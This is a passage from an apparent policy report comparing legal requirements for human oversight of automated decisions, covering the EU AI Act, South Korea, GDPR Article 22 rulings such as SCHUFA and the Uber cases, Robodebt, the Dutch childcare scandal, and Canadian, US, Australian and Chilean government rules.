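| Oversight of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | August 2, 2030 |

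The EU's requirement is therefore still emerging under the earlier definition of a strong requirement. It is binding law that defines powers and names who must comply, but no regulator can yet enforce Article 14 or Article 26 against the supermarket or its supplier.

Even after December 2027, the rules won't cover many systems. A high-risk system already on the market by then falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals of the European Union's amendment, selling one unit in time exempts the whole type and model. If the software company makes its first sale in November 2027, it could sell the same unchanged tool to other employers in 2029, and neither the company nor those employers would have any oversight duties. Software changes often, so the exemption may end fairly quickly for most hiring tools. But it still gives companies a reason to launch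 early and put off redesigns, including ones that would make oversight easier. The 2030 deadline in the table closes this gap only for public authorities.

The amendment also changes how Article 14 applies to some products. AI in machinery will mostly come under the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to that law that apply by August 2, 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit Article 14 where a sector's own law protects people at least as well. It can't limit Article 26 in this way, so a hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers.

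### Standards and guidelines

Technical standards should supply much of the detail that Article 14 lacks. They are voluntary, but a provider that follows a harmonised standard, one cited in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025.

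By October 2026 the European standards bodies had completed one harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026. The Commission announced on October 19 that it had cited the standard, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026). The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its own processes. A provider can use it to show that someone was responsible for designing a system's override, but following it creates no presumption that the override satisfies Article 14.

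The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Germany's standards body DIN, lists its publication date as August 7, 2026, with a public enquiry that ran until October 7. The draft indicates what the experts expect, but following it gives providers no presumption of compliance. According to DIN's summary, it contains terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector and is intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which are mostly providers. The finished standard may therefore help a software company that provides an AI system much more than a supermarket that uses one, even though the supermarket has the harder task.

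Access to the process is also a problem. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft, which is little for a software company but a barrier for a trade union or charity that wants to comment on rules affecting job applicants. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make AI standard-setting more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

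The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply the high-risk requirements. The 2026 amendment extended this task to Article 26, so the guidelines should now cover how deployers use AI systems as well as how providers build them. The amendment set a deadline of August 1, 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product law. It set none for the oversight guidelines, and says only in general terms that support should arrive "in due time". Some national authorities have already issued their own guidance. The *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, offers measures for implementing Article 14. A Spanish company can use them to prepare, but they don't bind the courts or regulators in other countries.

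### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, nearly two years before the EU's rules for hiring tools will apply. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the country's approach as combining development policy with a comprehensive AI statute. The oversight duty is a small part of that approach.

The Act's stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that both poses a significant risk and operates in a listed field. The fields include energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear safety, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, student assessment and public services. They also include judgments that greatly affect someone's rights, such as hiring and loan screening, so the CV tool could also count as high-impact in Korea.

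Operators of high-impact AI must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically feasible, protect users and keep documents. They must also provide "human management and supervision", which this report calls human oversight. Unlike Article 14, the Act does not list what an overseer must be able to understand, override or stop.

The government's enforcement decree for the Act adds some accountability. Operators must keep their documents for five years and publish the main points of their measures on their websites, along with the name and contact details of the person who manages and supervises the system. The EU has no similar rule on publishing the overseer's identity. Publishing a name gives people someone to contact, but the decree does little to ensure that this person has the power to change anything.

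The Korean Act's main weakness is that, unlike Article 26, it does not require users of AI to appoint an overseer. Its duties fall on "AI business operators", meaning companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. An employer that buys a hiring tool to choose its own staff appears to be only a "user". The software company would have to arrange human management of the tool it sells, but Elena's employer could leave it running unattended. Korean civil-society groups criticised this gap when the Act took effect, pointing out that hospitals and banks could also count as users, leaving the patients and borrowers affected by their systems with little protection.

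Under the science ministry's guidance, a system may also fall outside the high-impact category if a person makes the final decision. The reasoning is that such a system poses less risk, which is true if the person really decides. But a company could have someone approve every recommendation and so avoid the duties that would have required it to document whether that person's oversight was meaningful.

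Korea's penalties are light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly US$20,000). If a company fails to provide human management, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines, so they would begin in January 2027 at the earliest. Korea's requirement is binding and in force but still emerging, because it leaves the overseer's powers undefined and has so far not been backed by fines.

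### China

China spreads its duties over several regulations, each for a particular technology. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to set up ways for staff to intervene manually in what appears on prominent pages such as home screens and lists of trending topics. Rules on synthetic media from January 2023 require providers to review users' inputs and the system's outputs, by technical means or by hand. The generative AI measures of August 2023 require training for the people who label data for a model, and spot checks of their work. These duties put people to work on AI systems, but largely to control what the public sees. They would do little for a job applicant whom a hiring tool had wrongly ranked last, who would have to rely on the Personal Information Protection Law and its separate provision on automated decisions.

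## When can a person insist on a human decision?

If a hiring tool wrongly ranks a job applicant last, China's Personal Information Protection Law lets her refuse the resulting decision, provided that the company made it solely by automated means and it has a major effect on her rights and interests. She can also ask for an explanation. Many data protection laws contain some version of this right. The right belongs to the person affected and applies whether or not the software counts as AI, whereas the duties in the EU's AI Act fall on companies.

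In a country without an AI statute, the right to a human decision is often the only binding rule on human oversight. Onunga's *Bridging global and local influences* (2026) describes Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 as the country's primary legal safeguard against harmful automated decisions, since its AI bill was still before the Senate in mid-2026. The Act's wording, like that of several other countries' laws, closely follows Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and produced the best-known rulings.

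### Article 22, step by step

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The leading case on its meaning is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union usually called *SCHUFA* after the credit agency involved. The court held that the right applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and it has one of those effects.

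The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the court reads the word broadly. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The supermarket's old recruitment system, which rejected everyone who scored below 50, would clearly be covered.

"Solely" is harder to apply, because almost any company can put an employee somewhere in the process. According to the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the guidelines of Europe's data protection authorities treat a decision as solely automated when no human meaningfully intervenes. A symbolic gesture doesn't count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

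Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the CJEU held that it is a prohibition, which a company can breach even if nobody objects. A regulator can therefore act without waiting for a complaint, which matters because many people never learn that software decided their case.

The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may leave a decision to software if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The court added that a law authorising automated decisions must provide the same minimum. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

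A lender that relies on one of the exceptions can let its software refuse a loan without human involvement. A person reviews the case only if the applicant asks, so the review helps only people who suspect a mistake.

Much also depends on the meaning of "necessary". An online lender can argue that it could not offer tiny loans at a reasonable price if employees had to read every application. A critic can reply that automation is merely cheaper, and that the lender could at least have someone read the refusals. The lender's argument is stronger for a €50 loan than for a mortgage, where an hour of an employee's time is a small part of the cost.

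### When a credit score is already a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that the lenders who bought its scores made the actual decisions.

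The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected a woman's complaint about her credit score. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU ruled that it is if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer whose score was insufficient.

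The court was worried that OQ would get no explanation from either company. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could say that it had merely done preparatory work and owed her no explanation. The bank would owe her one but couldn't give it, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has the information. It also means that SCHUFA itself needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, since the law regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

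The same reasoning could apply to other suppliers. If Elena, the recruiter with 14 seconds per application, follows the hiring tool's ranking almost every time, the software company's ranking might also count as a decision. But the judgment doesn't define how much reliance is "strong". A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly meets the test, but a bank that approves a third of low-scoring applicants after looking at their payslips may not. Its applicants probably need the protection less.

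### When human review doesn't count

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola tested the meaning of "solely" in the Dutch courts. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court decided two cases they had brought against Uber and one against Ola. It ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

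Uber did better at first. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the case, Uber's software flagged possible fraud, and the company closed a driver's account only if two employees of its risk team agreed. The district court accepted this as human intervention, so Article 22 did not apply to the four drivers who had lost their accounts.

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding. It held that the decisions were solely automated because the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found Uber had wrongly refused the information requests of three of the four drivers. Having two reviewers made no difference, because the court looked at what they contributed. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data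 protection rights* (2023) stresses that the finding rested on the facts of the case, so another company's two-person review might pass.

The appeal rulings also set out what an explanation must contain. Metikoš reports that the companies had to disclose the factors they considered and their relative weight at an aggregated level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Trade secrets could justify withholding some of this information, but not all. The CJEU ruled similarly in February 2025, in a case against the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of her credit rating. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had actually used her data, and that a regulator or court should settle any dispute about trade secrets.

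But the Amsterdam court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises the limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of Austria's regulator, which in 2020 upheld a request about a decision that was only partly automated. Under the Dutch ruling, a company that adds a competent reviewer avoids both the prohibition and the duty to explain. The reviewer may well improve the decisions, but people learn less about how the company made them. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to close part of this gap by giving people an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, even when a person was involved.

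In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty under Article 22 so far. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that helped with the case, explains that Uber's systems suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) places the conduct between 2018 and 2022.

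Uber disputes much of this and will appeal, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says that it never automated permanent removals, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The last figure is relevant to whether the fine is proportionate, but it doesn't show whether a person reviewed those cases.

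A French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, and the fine came six years later. A fine that late is little help to a driver who needed the income right away, although the drivers may still seek compensation.

Another Dutch case could extend the right from decisions about losing work to decisions about pay. In a collective action, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber's software makes unlawful automated decisions each time it sets a driver's pay or allocates a ride. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, cites a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. The foundation commissioned that estimate, and no court has ruled on the claim. The case raises the difficult question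 of whether to assess such decisions singly or together, since one badly paid ride hardly affects a driver significantly but thousands of them determine the driver's income.

### The UK's looser rule and the EU's proposal

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Companies no longer need one of the three exceptions to leave a significant decision to software, unless the decision uses sensitive data. If it doesn't, they must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

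The Act also states that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and requires companies to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The UK therefore has a clearer definition than Article 22 but a weaker rule. Uber's automatic suspensions might have been lawful under the Act if the company had told each driver what had happened and promptly offered a human review. The change is smaller for refused borrowers, because lenders could often already rely on the contract exception.

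The European Commission has proposed moving the EU partly in the same direction. Its draft would list the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and would let a company use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. That would largely settle the argument about "necessary" in the lender's favour. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the rule would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

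The proposed change to Article 22 may not become law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise among the member states that appeared to drop it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) expects the European Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, and says any line can still change before the institutions reach a deal. Until then, Article 22 applies as it stands.

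### What a refused borrower can demand in five countries

Small loans by mobile phone are a good test of the right outside Europe, because software decides them quickly and many borrowers have no bank they could use instead. Onunga gives the example of M-KOPA, a company in Kenya that uses predictive analytics to assess people who want to buy solar equipment or a smartphone on credit and have little or no access to banks. The table compares what five national laws offer someone when software refuses their application.

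| Law | Does it restrict solely automated decisions? | Can she demand a human? | What else can she demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Data Protection Act 2019, section 35 | Yes, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent | Yes, by requesting a new decision that is not solely automated | Written notice that software decided, and a written reply to her request |
| Nigeria, Data Protection Act 2023, section 37 | Yes, with the same three exceptions | Yes, "human intervention" | A chance to give her view and contest the decision |
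| South Africa, Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), section 71 | Yes, for decisions based on profiling, with exceptions for contracts and for laws or codes of conduct | Not expressly | A chance to make representations, and enough information about the underlying logic to do so |
| Brazil, General Data Protection Law, Article 20 | No | No, only a "review" | Clear information about the criteria, subject to trade secrets |
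| India, Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 | No | No | Correction of her data and a response to her grievance |

Kenya's section is the most practical for a borrower because it includes a procedure. The lender must notify her as soon as reasonably practicable, and she can then ask it either to reconsider or to make a new decision. A new decision is the better choice for her because the Act doesn't say that a person must reconsider the old one. Nigeria's law is closer to the European text and explicitly mentions human intervention.

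South Africa's law protects companies as well as individuals, so a small business refused credit could also use it. The lender must explain the logic behind the decision well enough for the applicant to respond. But section 71 doesn't require a person to consider the response, so the lender could arguably enter the new facts and run the same model again.

Brazil deliberately removed the right to a human reviewer. The 2018 law originally let people ask for a review "by a natural person", but a presidential measure deleted those words in December 2018, before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore human review in 2019, leaving the details to the data protection authority, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision and Congress let the veto stand. A company may therefore have a second program check the first. This could catch a data-entry error, but it doesn't help someone who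 wants a person to consider her circumstances. The law does give the authority a useful power that individuals lack, which is to audit a system for discrimination if a company withholds information as a trade secret.

India's Act instead requires a company that is likely to use personal data to make a decision about someone to ensure that the data are complete, accurate and consistent. If the lender has confused an applicant with a defaulter of the same name, that duty and her right to correction may solve the problem. But if the data are right and the model is unfair, the Act gives her no right to have a person decide.

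### A refused loan, from the message to the regulator

Suppose Achieng, who sells vegetables in Kisumu in western Kenya, applies through an app for a loan of 5,000 shillings (about US$40) to restock her stall. She changed her SIM card last month, so the lender's model has only a very short phone history to work with and classifies her as a risk. Ten seconds later the app displays the message "You do not qualify at this time."

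Section 35 applies if software alone made the decision and the refusal significantly affects her. The lender might argue that $40 is too little to matter, and she could answer that it pays for a week's stock. The lender could also rely on the contract exception or on the consent she gave when she installed the app. Even so, the Act's notice procedure should let her ask for a new decision. A loan officer could then correct the error in a few minutes by looking at the two years of payments under her old number.

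Her first difficulty is finding out that she has this right. The app's message doesn't mention software, and she may assume that an employee turned her down or that she earns too little. Kenya's notice requirement should prevent this, but the lender decides for itself whether its process is solely automated. If the lender decides it isn't, it sends no notice, so she has little reason to challenge that decision.

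The lender can also have a clerk confirm each refusal within seconds. The Amsterdam appeal court would probably call that review symbolic, but its rulings don't bind Kenyan courts, and Kenya's Act doesn't define "solely". Achieng would also need evidence of how the clerk works, such as how long each review took and how often the clerk disagreed with the software. The lender holds those records, and she can't easily get them without the regulator's help.

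If the lender bought the score from a credit bureau, Achieng may face the same problem as OQ in Germany. The lender may be unable to tell her why the score was low, and the bureau may say that it wasn't the one that refused her. The CJEU closed this gap for EU residents by treating the score as a decision. A Kenyan court could adopt the same reasoning because the Kenyan and EU texts are so similar, but it would not have to.

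Even a successful request might not get her the loan, because the law entitles her only to a new decision. If the loan officer sees only the same score, or has instructions never to approve anyone below a certain number, the applicant will wait longer and get the same answer. The officer needs to know about the old SIM card and have the authority to reach a different decision.

Regulators in developing countries have enforced data protection law against lenders, but for conduct other than automated decisions. In September 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner fined Mulla Pride, which ran two loan apps, nearly 3 million shillings for misusing people's contact details to chase debts. Victims could show the regulator the threatening messages on their phones. A borrower refused by software has only a one-line message, so the regulator would have to inspect the lender's systems to prove a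 breach. Ethiopia's first general data protection law, Proclamation 1321/2024, and Kyrgyzstan's Digital Code of 2025 are too recent to have much of an enforcement record.

In June 2024 a panel of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice held that a driver removed from a ride-hailing platform was entitled under Article 20 to ask the company to review the decision. The article's wording doesn't require the company to have a person do the review.

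## How do governments apply the requirement to their own agencies?

A government can decide how its own agencies use AI without passing an AI law, because it controls their budgets, staff and purchases. A cabinet committee or budget office can issue a directive, put conditions in contracts, or make agencies publish a list of their AI systems. As with decrees, governments can adopt or withdraw these measures quickly.

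Oversight matters especially in public agencies because people can't go elsewhere. Someone refused welfare has no other office to apply to, whereas a refused borrower may find another lender. Two of the best-documented failures happened in welfare programmes, and neither depended on advanced AI.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments the government believed it had overpaid. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. When it had no fortnightly figures from an employer, it divided the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights.

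Averaging a year's income across fortnights is accurate only for people with steady earnings. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits in the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

Before Robodebt, a welfare officer normally investigated such a mismatch before raising a debt, and could ask the employer for payslips. The scheme removed that step and instead sent the student a letter asking her to explain the difference. If she didn't reply or couldn't find payslips that might be years old, it calculated a debt from the average.

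Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in June 2021. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

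People outside the automated process also had chances to stop it. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, but the scheme went ahead. From 2017, some tribunal members cancelled individual debts for the same reason. The government didn't appeal those decisions, and it kept using averaging on everyone else. The right of appeal therefore helped some of the people who used it but didn't correct the system.

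The Australian government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019. The Royal Commission later recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle and began consulting on the framework in November 2024.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration kept a human check, but it was ineffective. For several years, the administration used a model that scored parents' applications for childcare allowance by their risk of error or fraud, and sent those with the highest scores to an employee for review. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these employees received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. They knew that an application was suspicious but did not know which claim to check.

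The scores were also unfair. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax administration had discriminated by using applicants' nationality as a risk indicator. In 2021 it fined the finance ministry €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

Officials then applied the law harshly. A parent who could prove she had paid most, but not all, of her share of the costs might have to repay the whole allowance, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros over several years. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, supported this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so even an official who saw that a demand was out of proportion had little power to reduce it.

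A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, so these payments alone come to more than €1.2 billion.

Parliament changed the law in 2020 so that officials could take hardship into account. The government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022, and the data protection authority set up a unit in 2023 to coordinate the supervision of algorithms.

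### Canada's directive

Canada has one of the most detailed sets of rules for automated decisions by government. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that manages federal spending and administration, launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The government last amended it in June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability and the monitoring of systems, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive makes a named senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme, responsible for each system.

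The directive covers simple software as well as AI. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a system is covered if it replaces or assists human judgment at any point in an administrative decision, even if an officer makes the final decision. A model that only scores applicants for risk, like the Dutch one, would count. The directive doesn't cover systems that only automate calculations or apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age. A department would have a weak case for excluding Robodebt's averaging as a calculation, because the formula wasn't in the law and it replaced an officer's investigation.

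Suppose a Canadian department builds a system that reads applications for a disability benefit and recommends whether to approve each one. At the start of the design phase, its staff must complete a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It includes 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The last column of the table below gives invented scores for the disability system.

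| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Disability system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, such as whether it serves vulnerable groups | 10 | 22 | 15 |
| System, such as who developed it | 9 | 17 | 11 |
| Algorithm, such as whether it can explain its output | 9 | 15 | 11 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Impact, such as effects on rights, health and income | 20 | 52 | 33 |
| Data, such as use of personal information | 16 | 55 | 26 |
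| Total | 65 | 169 | 98 |

The disability system scores 58% of the maximum, which places it at Level III. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) up to 100%. A human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal study, describes the same rule.

The next table lists duties that appear in both the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and the draft of the latest amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

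| Duty | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| Expert review, with at least a summary published | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation for a person refused a benefit | Reasons for that decision | Reasons for that decision | Reasons for that decision |
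| Permission to operate | No approval above assistant deputy minister | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

For the disability benefit, an officer must therefore decide each case after seeing the recommendation. The department must train that officer, give refused applicants an explanation and tell them how to challenge the decision. It must complete the questionnaire again before launch, to confirm that the answers match the system it built, and publish the result.

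A serious weakness of the scoring is that a department can lower a system's risk score enough to let it decide alone. Another 41 questions cover how the department is managing the risks, for example through consultation, privacy protection and audit trails. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for these answers can deduct 15% from its risk score. With that deduction, the disability system's score would fall from 98 to 83.3, about 49% of the maximum. This would put it in Level II, where no human has to make the decision.

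Rewarding precautions gives departments a reason to take them. But consulting widely and protecting privacy don't replace an officer's judgment about whether someone is too ill to work. With credit for such precautions, any system with a risk score between about 51% and 59% could no longer need a human to make the decision.

Staff who don't know the answer to a question must also choose the lowest-scoring option. On the risk questions, a department that knows less about its system may therefore get a lower impact level. Expert review and publication might expose such gaps, but the department does the initial scoring itself.

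Having a human make the final decision also isn't enough by itself, since the Dutch employees were reviewing cases too. The 2024 draft would address this more directly by requiring departments to record complaints and each time a human overrides the system, and to use those records to find and correct problems. Like the override rates that Singapore recommends monitoring, these records could reveal officers who never disagree with the system.

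### Gaps in Canada's coverage

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which, like the Dutch tax administration, pays benefits to families. It also excludes national security systems and any system that predates April 2020, unless a department has significantly modified that older system. Departments can ask a review board for an exception to particular requirements.

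The Treasury Board's secretariat, which is part of the government, monitors compliance with Canada's directive. The directive's 2023 version allows the Board to impose any measure available under the country's financial administration law. This makes the directive more enforceable than voluntary guidance and brings it close to a strong requirement. However, the government both wants faster, cheaper services and decides whether to punish departments that automate them badly.

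### The US memorandum

US agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued in April 2025. It replaced one that the Biden administration had issued about a year earlier. The main duties in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety.

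Agencies must carry out seven minimum practices for such AI:

- test it before use;
- assess its impact, with an internal reviewer who didn't help to develop it;
- monitor its performance and any harm it causes;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
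- collect feedback from users and the public.

Unlike Canada's directive, the memorandum sets no level at which a human must make the final decision. OMB reasonably allows some flexibility because a safety mechanism may have to act immediately to prevent harm, but that reason doesn't apply to a benefit claim that takes weeks to process.

OMB tells US agencies that a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Unlike in South Korea, then, having a person make the final decision doesn't by itself take a system out of that category.

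The US definition of AI is narrower than Canada's definition of an automated system. The memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025) excludes systems that only follow rules written by humans, so it would not cover a formula like Robodebt's. The oversight requirement might also not apply to the Dutch model if an agency argued that the model's score only selected cases for review and was not a "principal basis" for refusing them.

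Each agency must appoint a Chief AI Officer, who tracks high-impact uses and can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system. To grant a waiver, the officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer approves them, but agencies must still apply the practices where practicable.

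Chief AI Officers have conflicting tasks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes them as "change agents and AI advocates", yet they also decide when a safeguard is so inconvenient that it should be waived. Publishing the waivers limits this conflict only if agencies give real reasons for them. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) found that two of the four agencies she examined had not disclosed whether they had any waivers. A third, which supervises offenders in the community, was still developing its procedure for handling waivers.

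Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document the minimum practices, and must safely stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. Given their record, it is uncertain whether they will. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by earlier federal AI policies. Nearly half of agencies had not published the required inventories of their AI.

Later changes have dealt with purchasing. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to require contract terms on "unbiased" output when they buy language models. Agencies must also let their staff report outputs that break those principles, but this rule doesn't require anyone to review decisions made with those outputs. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

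### Australia's policy after Robodebt

Australia also relies on a government policy, the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government. Version 2.0 took effect on December 15, 2025, with some duties phased in later. Agencies must name officials accountable for carrying out the policy and an owner for each use of AI that it covers. They must keep an internal register of those uses and assess their impact. They must also publish a statement about how they use AI, including where it may significantly affect the public without human review.

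A named owner makes it harder for officials to pass responsibility between departments, as they could with Robodebt's formula. But the policy, unlike Canada's, does not set a level at or above which a human must make the decision, and it exempts defence and the intelligence agencies. It also uses the OECD's definition of AI, under which a system infers how to produce its output. Robodebt's formula only divided a number by 26, so Australia's AI policy might not cover a new version of it. The law proposed by the Royal Commission remains important because it would cover automated decisions whether or not they use AI.

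### Oversight through purchasing and registers

Governments buy much of their software, so they can also make oversight a condition of purchase. Chile's central purchasing body, ChileCompra, does this through Procurement Directive 44, which advises public bodies on buying AI. ChileCompra has also worked with GobLab, a public innovation lab at Adolfo Ibáñez University, on standard tender terms for data science and AI projects.

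Setting oversight requirements through procurement contracts suits a country with a small or new regulator. Chile's data protection agency was due to start work only in December 2026, whereas ChileCompra, the public procurement agency, already deals with public bodies and their suppliers every day. A ministry buying a benefits system could require an override button, reasons for each recommendation, logs of what officers did and training for those officers. If the supplier didn't deliver them, the ministry could withhold payment without waiting for a regulator to investigate.

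An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, and may find later that the supplier treats the model's workings as a trade secret. Canada's directive deals with this by requiring departments to secure the right to test proprietary systems and to let outside experts audit them.

Purchasing rules depend on the buyer to apply them. ChileCompra's directives are guidance, and a ministry that wants a cheap system quickly may leave out the oversight terms or never enforce them. Even with good terms, the ministry must supply a capable overseer, as deployers must under the EU's AI Act. Purchasing rules also don't cover systems that an agency develops itself.

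Public registers can cover both the AI systems that agencies buy and those they build. Journalists, courts and affected people can use them to find out that a system exists, which is often the first thing they need to know to challenge it. Fewer than one in five countries require governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026).

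Even a government with detailed rules may struggle to list its AI systems. In November 2025, Canada published an early version of its AI register, compiled partly from impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and responses to freedom-of-information requests. The use of these sources suggests that officials had no complete list, more than five years after the directive began to apply.

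## Which public bodies check that oversight happens?

Elena and her manager are best placed to report that she has 14 seconds for each application, but both work for the company that set the limit. Canada's Treasury Board has a similar conflict because it is part of the government whose departments it monitors. A binding duty of human oversight therefore needs a supervisor independent of the organisation it checks.

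### From a clause to a checked practice

Turning a clause in a law into a practice that someone has checked takes seven steps. The table shows them for the supermarket's hiring tool.

| Step | With the hiring tool | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A law names the body that supervises hiring tools | No body may ask questions, or each leaves the tool to another |
| Detailed rules | The supervisor explains what "competence" and "support" mean in practice | The supermarket decides for itself that 14 seconds is enough |
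| Assessment | The supermarket works out before launch which errors Elena could catch | It discovers a harmful setting only after rejecting people |
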